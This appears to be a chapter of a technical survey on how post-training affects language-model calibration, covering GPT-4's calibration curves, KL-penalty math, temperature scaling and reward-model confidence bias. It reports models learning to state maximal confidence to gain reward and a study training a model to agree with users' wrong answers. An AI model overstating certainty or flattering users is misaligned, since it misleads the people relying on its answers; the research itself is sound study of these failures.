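The calibration of pretrained models that answer directly is compatible with Gao's argument. Suppose we ask a model where a little-known painter was born, and it answers Lyon in 70% of samples and Lille in 30%. The model is calibrated if its most common answer to such questions is right 70% of the time. But it states each answer without hedging, because the people who wrote sentences like this had usually looked up the answer. A person who asks once has a 30% chance of getting "Lille", with no hint that the model usually gives another answer.

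The calibration and the lack of doubt both come from the blind guessing in the receptionist example. If a model guesses a missing fact according to its own estimate, how often it gives each answer reveals that estimate.

This works only if the writers were usually right, so a widespread misconception will make the model's confidence too high. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect pretrained models to behave differently on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that dataset, but they used prompts that listed the right answer among the options.

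Kalai and colleagues give an example of guessing by DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that had been trained further after pretraining. They asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The disagreement between the answers was good reason to doubt them, but none of the replies warned that the date might be wrong.

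A developer could use disagreement between samples to decide when a model should ask for help. If asking guarantees a right answer but carries a penalty of 0.2, as in the earlier example, a program could collect 50 responses and ask whenever the largest group of matching answers makes up less than 80% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues note that needing so many samples is a practical drawback. The program would also be deciding when to ask, instead of the model.

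Having calibrated answer frequencies also does not ensure that a model can report its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues did not study stated confidence. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the confidence the model stated before reward training barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues showed that further training can enable a model to predict, before it answers a question, the chance that it will answer correctly. They collected 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions and used the results to train an extra output that makes this prediction. The training was supervised, with a log loss, but the labels recorded the model's own successes and failures instead of a person's behaviour.

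The 52-billion-parameter model's predictions of whether it would answer correctly were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, its predictions were far too low. Their Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time. After the researchers added LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training, the score improved to 0.108.

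Fine-tuning can also remove the disagreement between samples that such methods use. If it makes the model answer "Lyon" in all 50 samples without teaching it anything new about the painter, repeated sampling no longer reveals any uncertainty.

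## GPT-4's calibration curves before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning removes uncertainty from a model's answers is a pair of reliability diagrams in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. One shows the pretrained model, and the other shows the same model after post-training, which is any training that follows pretraining. Both diagrams use the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects.

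### What the two curves show

OpenAI plotted the probabilities the model gave to all four letters, A, B, C and D. Each question therefore appears four times, once for the right option and three times for wrong ones.

The pretrained model's points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074, about ten times as high. The post-trained model's curve stays fairly close to the diagonal where the model gave an option a probability of 10–40%, but drops well below it at 60–90%, so the model was overconfident about the options it favoured.

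Counting all four letters lowers the measured error. Suppose a model gives one letter a 90% probability and splits the rest equally among the other three, and the favoured letter is right 70% of the time. The gap is 20 points for that letter but only about 7 for each of the others, so the ECE is 0.10. Kadavath and colleagues counted only the model's most likely answer in their ECE, which would give 0.20 here. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, its ECE of 0.074 would be about 0.15 by their method.

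Post-training didn't make GPT-4 less accurate. The pretrained and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and the post-trained version did much better on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

OpenAI published little about the training between the two curves. The report names reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference tuning that uses a reward model, but gives no further details of the method. The system card, a companion document about the model's risks, outlines the process. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate demonstrations. It then trained a reward model on people's rankings of outputs and used PPO to increase the reward. GPT-4 itself provided a second source of reward by checking outputs against written rules, for example on whether to refuse a dangerous request. The outline mentions no reward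 for reporting confidence accurately.

The diagrams show calibration only before and after post-training, so we can't tell from them how much of the change came from imitation and how much from rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement that accompanied the report, attributes the change to "our current post-training process" as a whole. OpenAI also did not report how many questions it used, how it chose them or how it worded the prompts.

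### Why rewarding answers makes a model more certain

A reward for right answers would be enough to produce a change of this kind, as the earlier two-option example showed. Say that A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and let x be the probability that the model answers A. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

This is a straight line, so each increase in x gains as much as the last, and the best choice is x = 1.

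The pretraining objective is a curve instead. Its average is 0.7 log x + 0.3 log(1 − x), and the slope, 0.7/x − 0.3/(1 − x), is zero at x = 0.7.

A KL penalty stops the model short of certainty. To see where, write the penalised objective in full:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y))

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), which allows the two sums to merge:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

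Dividing p(y) exp(r(y)/β) by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, π\*. The objective is then

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means π equals π\*. This is the tilting formula that earlier sections used without proof.

With two possible answers, training under the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Here the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, and the starting odds are 7 to 3.

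| Penalty coefficient β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 99% |

A is still right 70% of the time in every row, so the model becomes overconfident even though the reward contains no error.

The change in the odds depends on the difference in reward divided by β. A reward model that scores right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones can therefore have the same effect as a perfect checker if the penalty is weak enough. If it gave A and B the same reward, the odds would stay at 7 to 3. OpenAI published neither the size of its rewards nor its value of β, so outsiders can't calculate how far GPT-4's curve should have moved. Most of the training probably also involved ordinary replies instead of exam letters, and the formula doesn't show how a change in one affects the other. A reward model that gives answers higher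 scores just for sounding confident would add to the overconfidence.

### What an answer's probability means after training

The change in calibration surprised some readers on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. In a 2023 thread titled *GPT-4*, one commenter called it "weird and concerning", and another considered it a bad sign for alignment in general. A third replied that it was an example of mode collapse, a known tendency of fine-tuned models to concentrate their outputs on a few possibilities.

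Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop RLHF, thought the result was to be expected. If a model puts 80% on A and 20% on B, he wrote, he would probably want it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than answer B one time in five. Given the right prompt, a pretrained model's probabilities are its estimate of which answer would come next in a text. After RLHF, they describe a policy for getting high ratings, which should put all its probability on the best response. The model's probability of answering "yes" therefore stops being an estimate of whether "yes" is correct.

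One commenter assumed that the diagrams showed how sure the model said it was when OpenAI asked, and that the tuned model exaggerated to impress its raters. Christiano replied that the confidence almost certainly came from the token probabilities, which is also what OpenAI's caption describes. The commenter accepted this but still suspected a deeper fault, comparing the training to a process that writes false data to memory.

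Another commenter thought that training on factual questions should still amount to a proper loss, at least where the model has to answer yes or no. Given enough varied training data, the model would then give each answer with the probability that the answer is right. Christiano agreed that RLHF probably doesn't work this way, and thought it probably wouldn't even if the model stated its uncertainty as a number, because the learned reward handles quantitative trade-offs poorly. But he considered this separate from the diagrams, since a model that must choose one word will look badly calibrated if it always chooses the likelier one. The other commenter conceded that asking the model might recover its uncertainty, but still saw value in a direct incentive to keep the token probabilities calibrated.

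When a question has a fixed list of options, a system can give the user the better answer every time and still keep calibrated probabilities. If the model assigns 80% and 20% to two options, a program can leave those probabilities unchanged and always print the more likely letter. Rewarding only sampled answers can't produce this arrangement, because the model has to change its probabilities to raise its average reward.

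Christiano's account did not explain why calibration is so much better at 10–40% than at 60–90%. One commenter asked why this would happen if training simply pushes probability onto the best answer.

Part of the reason may be that the questions have four options. If a model assigns 25% to each letter, all four get the same average reward, so the tilt doesn't change the probabilities. Distortion should therefore be small near 25% and grow above it. The table applies the formula, with β = 0.4, to an invented model that starts out calibrated and splits the remaining probability equally among the other three letters.

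| How often the letter is right | Confidence after training | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4 points too low |
| 30% | 34% | 4 points too high |
| 50% | 70% | 20 points too high |
| 60% | 83% | 23 points too high |

This resembles the pattern the commenter noticed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many real questions have only two plausible options, and for those the formula distorts low and high probabilities equally.

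Gao's argument applies only when a model can take an action, such as asking for help, whose value depends on the model's confidence. The GPT-4 curves do not refute the argument, because the model had to pick one of four letters and had no such option.

### Recovering the uncertainty with one temperature

The comparison to writing false data to memory raises the question of whether training erases the differences between the original probabilities or only exaggerates them. Experiments can address this, because shrinking the probabilities again should correct exaggeration but can't restore differences that have been erased.

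A temperature adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order, so the model's first choice stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on a model they had fine-tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, whose answer probabilities looked very badly calibrated. Using the same temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

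The two-answer example suggests why a single temperature can correct so much of the miscalibration. With β at 0.4, training turned 70% into 86%, and a temperature of 2.5 turns 86% back into 68%. Reversing the change exactly would take a temperature of about 2.2 for an answer that is right 70% of the time and 1.9 for one that is right 90% of the time, so a single value between them is nearly right for both. When β is 0.1, the 70% answer needs a temperature of about 5.7. When the model gives A exactly 100%, no temperature can recover the original probabilities, because every question then has the same ones.

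Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair. OpenAI did not report a similar test for GPT-4.

A single temperature was less successful in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They tested two corrections on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model that had also gone through RLHF. One used the same temperature everywhere, and the other added a small network that uses the model's internal state to choose a temperature for each token. The table gives the ECE on three tests.

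| Test | No correction | One temperature | Temperature for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

Xie and colleagues may have put the single temperature at a disadvantage by fitting it to every token in a large set of general chat responses, since few of those tokens carry a fact or an answer. A temperature fitted to answer letters might have done better on MMLU. A single temperature also did much better on another model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where it cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.065, almost as low as the 0.061 that the adaptive method reached.

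The added network was also trained with a loss designed for calibration. The loss favoured more confidence in the model's first guess at a token when that guess was right, and spreading the probability over the whole vocabulary when it was wrong. Two other losses gave ECEs of 0.149 and 0.226 on MMLU, compared with 0.125 with this one, so the choice of loss explains part of the improvement. But the network's only input was the model's internal state, and its success on tests unrelated to its training data suggests that this state contained information about likely errors that the output probabilities did not show clearly.

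### Repeating the comparison with newer models

The two versions of GPT-4 differed in training and may also have differed in prompt format. Tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks each part as the user's or the assistant's, while pretrained models usually receive plain text. The template alone might therefore explain some of the lost calibration.

To separate the two effects, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on MMLU in three conditions: the pretrained version with a plain prompt, the tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the tuned version with the question in its chat template. The table shows the ECE of the token probabilities.

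| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. The template's effect is an estimate, because the chat prompt also worded the instruction slightly differently. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. Higher accuracy would normally lower the ECE of an overconfident model, so the models' confidence must have risen by more than their accuracy.

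These values are not on the same scale as GPT-4's 0.074. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE that counts all four options, but their results fit an ECE calculated on the chosen answer alone. Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right in the chat template. Even if it had given every chosen answer a probability of 100%, its ECE over all four options would have been only about 0.21. Over the chosen answers alone it would have been 0.42, the figure in the table. The tuned model therefore gave nearly every answer it chose a probability close to 100%, whether or not the answer was right.

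*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) reports a similar result in three other comparisons between pretrained and tuned versions of models. Tuning consistently raised confidence and worsened calibration but changed accuracy little. The models' explanations for their answers also became more alike, which is consistent with mode collapse.

Neither experiment separates the effect of rewards from that of imitation. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer by comparing training methods. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

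### Asking a tuned model how sure it is

On Christiano's reading, a tuned model might still be able to report its uncertainty when asked. Tian and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with RLHF. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the science questions in SciQ, the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their answer probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

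The result shows that a model with poor token probabilities can still have some usable information about its own accuracy. But the error may still be large after being halved, and the comparison was with the tuned models' own probabilities. In the LessWrong thread, Christiano had compared stated confidence with the token probabilities of a pretrained model. He expected stated confidence to be much worse, and about equally good before and after RLHF.

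An experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tests both predictions. They showed their models each of the four options in turn and asked how confident they were, as a percentage, that it was right. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.39 for the pretrained versions, 0.55 for the tuned versions with a plain prompt, and 0.61 for the tuned versions with the chat template. Stated confidence was therefore much worse calibrated than the pretrained models' token probabilities, as Christiano expected. Its calibration also got worse with tuning, which he did not expect.

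The test was unusually hard on models that tend to agree. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that reported 100% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.71 after tuning. Tian and colleagues had used different models and questions, and had scored the models' confidence in their own answers. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the later one shows that asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't reliably fix poor calibration.

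Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then looked at whether it mattered who appeared to have given the answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation or in the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

- by 16 points, when they read it from the probability of "true"
- by 18 points, when the model stated a percentage
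- by 27 points, when the model chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high"

They call this ownership bias. The stated percentage rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Kadavath and colleagues had noted in 2022 that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own words from someone else's. A chat template supplies that information, and the tuned models evidently responded to it. The direction of the bias is surprising because tuned models have a reputation for agreeing with their users, which should raise their confidence in a user's answer.

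This suggests a simple correction, which is to copy the model's answer into the user's message before asking how sure it is. This reduced the ECE of the stated percentages by 0.18 on average, without any retraining. Average confidence fell by the same amount. Lowering every percentage equally could produce this result, so the lower ECE doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

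### Calibration in laboratories' own reports

Few later model reports include calibration diagrams like OpenAI's. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. All nine reports gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none gave any measure of calibration, let alone curves from before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense meant the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

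Developers could add the missing calibration measurements for multiple-choice tests with little extra work, because they already check which answers are right to report accuracy. Outside researchers can measure calibration themselves for models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, whose developers released both the pretrained and post-trained versions. They can't plot an equivalent of GPT-4's pretrained curve for a model whose pretrained version is private.

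## Human-preference reward models that favour confident answers

The sharpening that probably shaped GPT-4's calibration curves can occur without any error in the reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models make such an error by giving higher scores to answers that state more confidence.

The first experiment tested two pairs of public models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One model in each pair had received only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had then received preference tuning, with PPO for Llama3-8B and DPO for Tulu-2-7B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The supervised models used a fairly wide range of ratings, while the preference-tuned models mostly chose ratings near the top. The same happened on five other tests.

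High confidence alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because preference tuning may also have made the models more accurate. This comparison also doesn't show what the reward model had favoured.

### The same answer with two confidence scores

To test the reward models themselves, Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score, then appended a random score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The test had four conditions.

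| Condition | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen, no score | Rejected, no score |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low score | Rejected, high score |
| Chosen with confidence | Chosen, high score | Same response, low score |
| Rejected with confidence | Rejected, high score | Same response, low score |

The main test used ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO training, and the DPO version of Tulu-2. A DPO model can serve as a reward model because the tilting formula can be solved for the reward. The more training raised a response's probability, the higher the response's implicit reward.

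Without confidence scores, both models usually preferred the chosen response. When the chosen response had a low score and the rejected one a high score, they preferred the rejected response much more often. When the two responses were identical apart from their scores, they consistently preferred the one with the higher score, even if it was a rejected response, for which low confidence would have been more appropriate. Every other reward model that Leng and colleagues tested had the same bias to some degree. Removing the instruction asking for a score weakened the bias but did not eliminate it.

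The source of the bias is unclear. Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so reward models probably generalised from how confident ordinary answers sounded. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, but offers no measurements. Alternatively, confident answers in the training data may have been better on average. A reward model could then learn a reasonable rule that fails when confidence scores are random.

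### How the bias teaches a model to claim certainty

Suppose a reward model scores any answer 0.1 higher when it ends with "Confidence: 9" than when it ends with "Confidence: 3". The tilting formula then multiplies the odds of writing 9 rather than 3 by exp(0.1/β), whether the answer is right or wrong. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical model that starts out writing 9 after 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and 3 after the rest.

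| Penalty coefficient β | Writes 9 after a right answer | Writes 9 after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 76% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model started with useful information about its errors, and training on this reward removed it. Gao's argument assumes that an overconfident agent gets less reward. He warned about flawed rewards like this one, which gives such an agent more.

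Leng and colleagues' training runs show the effect. They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B using PPO with unmodified reward models. One run used ordinary prompts. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could reward that score. After the second run, Llama3-8B answered 10.46% of GSM8K problems correctly without reasoning, and its ECE was 0.8954. Its accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, as they would for a model that gave the maximum confidence score of 10 after every answer. Its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

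The run with ordinary prompts had a smaller effect. Llama3-8B's ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons (six tests, each with and without reasoning), although Leng and colleagues write that the run worsened calibration. Accuracy rose in all nine. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by about 2 points at most, but accuracy often rose more.

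### Retraining the reward model or adjusting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, neither of which requires knowing which answers are right. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. A standard reward model learns by minimising

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. PPO-M continues training an existing reward model on four versions of each pair, with high (h) and low (l) confidence scores added to the chosen response c and the rejected response r. The new loss is

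−log σ(R(c, h) − R(c, l)) − log σ(R(r, l) − R(r, h))

The first term favours high confidence on chosen responses, and the second favours low confidence on rejected ones. Where ratings were available, the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. Without this filter, the training might have penalised confidence in a rejected mathematics solution that reached the same answer as the chosen one.

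The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a score r̂ for the answer alone, and calculates the reward as

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the size of the adjustment. Δ is a running average of scores, which moves a tenth of the way towards the average of each new batch. The main experiments used w = 2, which simplifies the formula to

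r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ)

Confidence therefore works like the stake in a bet that the answer will score above average. If the average is 2, an answer that scores either 3 or 1 gets a reward of 2 with no confidence. With full confidence, the reward is 4 for a score of 3 and 0 for a score of 1.

The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets, for answers without reasoning. In the "PPO with scores" run, an unmodified reward model could reward the confidence number.

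| Model and test | Supervised | PPO | PPO with scores | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 0.861 (12%) | 0.884 (11%) | 0.895 (10%) | 0.839 (12%) | 0.803 (10%) |
| Llama3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.208 (72%) | 0.173 (76%) | 0.222 (77%) | 0.121 (77%) | 0.046 (77%) |
| Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.461 (41%) | 0.425 (47%) | 0.548 (44%) | 0.399 (47%) | 0.349 (45%) |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.863 (9%) | 0.868 (10%) | 0.885 (9%) | 0.796 (10%) | 0.816 (8%) |
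| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.163 (77%) | 0.177 (77%) | 0.177 (78%) | 0.116 (76%) | 0.131 (76%) |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.331 (57%) | 0.334 (58%) | 0.323 (60%) | 0.245 (61%) | 0.268 (59%) |

Both repairs lowered the ECE on all three tests and changed accuracy little. Letting the reward model score the number affected Mistral-7B less than Llama3-8B, perhaps because Mistral's training started with a KL penalty five times as large and used a learning rate one-fifth as large.

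When the models reasoned before answering GSM8K, PPO-C cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.257 to 0.155 and raised its accuracy from 74% to 76%. Compared with training on the unmodified reward model, PPO-M cut the ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. For Mistral-7B, the ECE fell from 0.415 to 0.338 with PPO-M and to 0.377 with PPO-C, while accuracy rose from 58% to about 60%. Scores on two tests of general chat quality stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

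### What the repairs leave unsolved

Much of the improvement came from lower stated confidence overall, rather than from better separation of right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B's average confidence was roughly 94% after ordinary PPO, 89% after PPO-M and 82% after PPO-C. Across the six tests without reasoning, PPO-M raised Llama3-8B's AUROC on three and lowered it on three. In an extreme case, PPO-M reduced Mistral-7B's ECE on SciQ to 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.51, barely above chance. The model got 88.8% of the questions right, so giving every answer a confidence of 9 out of 10 would have produced an ECE of 0.012.

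Neither repair gives the model an incentive to report its true chance of being right, because neither uses a proper scoring rule on correctness. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence, s. If right answers score 3, wrong answers score 1 and the average is 2, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 2.2. This is above the average, so stating 100% confidence earns the highest expected reward. With a 40% chance, the expected score is below the average, and stating 0% is best. Like a fixed penalty for asking a question, this reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above or below a threshold, and here the threshold moves with the average score.

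PPO-M has a similar problem. If answers of a certain kind are the chosen response with probability p, its loss is lowest when the high-confidence version gets a reward log(p/(1 − p)) higher than the low-confidence version. The reward model learns a sensible estimate of p, but a language model that maximises the reward will still give a high confidence score whenever p is above one half. The confidence scores in the training pairs were random within each range, so the reward model also doesn't learn to prefer a score of 7 to a score of 10.

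In practice the trained models did not jump between 0% and 100%. One reason may be that they rarely stated low confidence, so the reward had few low-confidence answers to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three models, before any training on confidence, stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Even their wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

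Both repairs also use human preference as a substitute for correctness. If raters prefer a well-written wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the model can get a higher reward by being confident in the wrong answer. Applying a proper scoring rule to answers that have been checked for correctness avoids this, but it requires questions with known answers.

Leng and colleagues got better results by adding the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss. On GSM8K with reasoning, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189, and its AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without the confidence comparisons, reached only 0.346 and 0.595. Confidence therefore became more informative as well as lower, although the AUROC on an object-counting test was still only 0.51.

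### The bias in newer reward models

Newer reward models still penalise answers that express doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They compared direct answers with hedged ones that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can do the task should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

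The reward models usually preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one. The main exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. When the right answer was hedged, the models chose it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. On GSM8K, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, preferred a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

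Fein and colleagues also adapted Leng's test, using the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each right answer, they found the label that earned the most reward, then checked whether higher labels went with questions that the reward model could answer correctly. The table shows this as a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Correlation | Correlation after full correction |
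|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 0.182 | 0.386 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.271 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.350 | 0.129 |

Most of the models' scores therefore depended partly on whether confidence was justified. The correction in the last column removes the directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish the confidence labels. It helped both Skywork-Qwen models but removed useful information from the two Llama-based models, which did better with half the correction. A similar correction for hedged wording nearly eliminated the accuracy loss in all five models. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models trained on the corrected rewards become better calibrated.

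Correcting a bias towards long answers might worsen the bias towards confident ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty for long answers encourages a model to drop its hedges, but its experiments did not test this explanation directly.

### Training a model to agree with users

Reward models can also favour answers that agree with the user. In another test by Fein and colleagues, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly. The five models preferred agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding such agreement (sycophancy) also damages the calibration of token probabilities.

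The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original instruction-tuned model, one fine-tuned on 3,000 correct trivia answers, and one trained to agree with users' wrong answers. The third was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for anything else. Words such as "definitely" and "certainly" could earn a bonus of up to 0.5, and no part of the reward depended on accuracy.

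Sahoo then measured the probabilities of the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Version | ECE | Accuracy | ECE before correction, 800 questions | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 55.6% | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Trivia fine-tuning | 0.099 | 53.9% | – | 0.037 |
| Agreement training | 0.103 | 54.9% | 0.107 | 0.042 |

The differences in the first column are too small to show that agreement training harmed calibration. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the agreement-trained and original models about 38% of the time, and 41% of the time for the trivia-trained model. The training may have been too weak, because the original model corrected the user's wrong answer in two of three prompts in a check beforehand, which left little agreement to reward. The calibration test also used plain exam questions, so it would miss any overconfidence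 that appears only when a user suggests an answer.

The correction, called matrix scaling, adjusts the four letter probabilities together, using 20 numbers fitted to 200 other questions. Sahoo concludes that some damage from the agreement training remained after correction, because that model's ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the trivia-trained model. But the original model's corrected ECE was higher than both, at 0.060. When the correction was fitted to only 50 questions, the agreement-trained model had a lower ECE than the trivia-trained model, at 0.077 compared with 0.108.

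## Training on right-or-wrong rewards against training on labels

When a question has a known answer, a program can check the response, so the reward doesn't depend on which responses people prefer. Yaldiz and colleagues used such questions to compare training on a binary correctness reward with supervised fine-tuning on the right answers.

### The same questions with two kinds of training

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on either CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, or content moderation, in which the model labels a message "safe" or "unsafe". They trained each model on 500 examples, then tested it on other examples from the same dataset and on a second dataset not used in its training.

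In supervised training, the model wrote its answer immediately, and the log loss raised the probability of the right one. Reinforcement training used GRPO with 32 responses per question, and the model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning before its answer. In both cases, confidence was the probability of the final answer token. The table shows the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in brackets.

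| Test | Before training | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.168 (80.5%) | 0.060 (81.3%) | 0.148 (83.8%) |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 0.072 (91.6%) | 0.043 (91.8%) | 0.049 (94.4%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.173 (81.8%) | 0.039 (88.1%) | 0.107 (88.8%) |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 0.155 (83.6%) | 0.068 (86.8%) | 0.135 (86.2%) |

GRPO lowered the ECE in all 12 comparisons (three models on four tests), but the models remained extremely overconfident, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the drop to higher accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the largest model's accuracy rose by 3.3 points while its ECE fell by 2.0 points. Its average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from about 97.3% to 98.6%, whereas supervised training reduced it to about 87.3%. By the same estimate, GRPO raised average confidence slightly in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

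### Why the answer token is always certain

To find out why the reward didn't help, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning could not improve calibration because there were almost no calibrated responses for it to reinforce.

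The researchers suspected that the answer token only copies a decision already reached in the reasoning. To test this, they chose questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced the reasoning for each with reasoning from a different question with a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. An answer token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, even when that reasoning belongs to another question.

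A correctness reward would not favour calibrated responses even if there were enough of them, because it ignores confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues argue in an appendix that even if a model began with calibrated answer tokens, each rewarded answer would raise the probability of its token. They expect the result to hold for models that start out calibrated but have not tested this.

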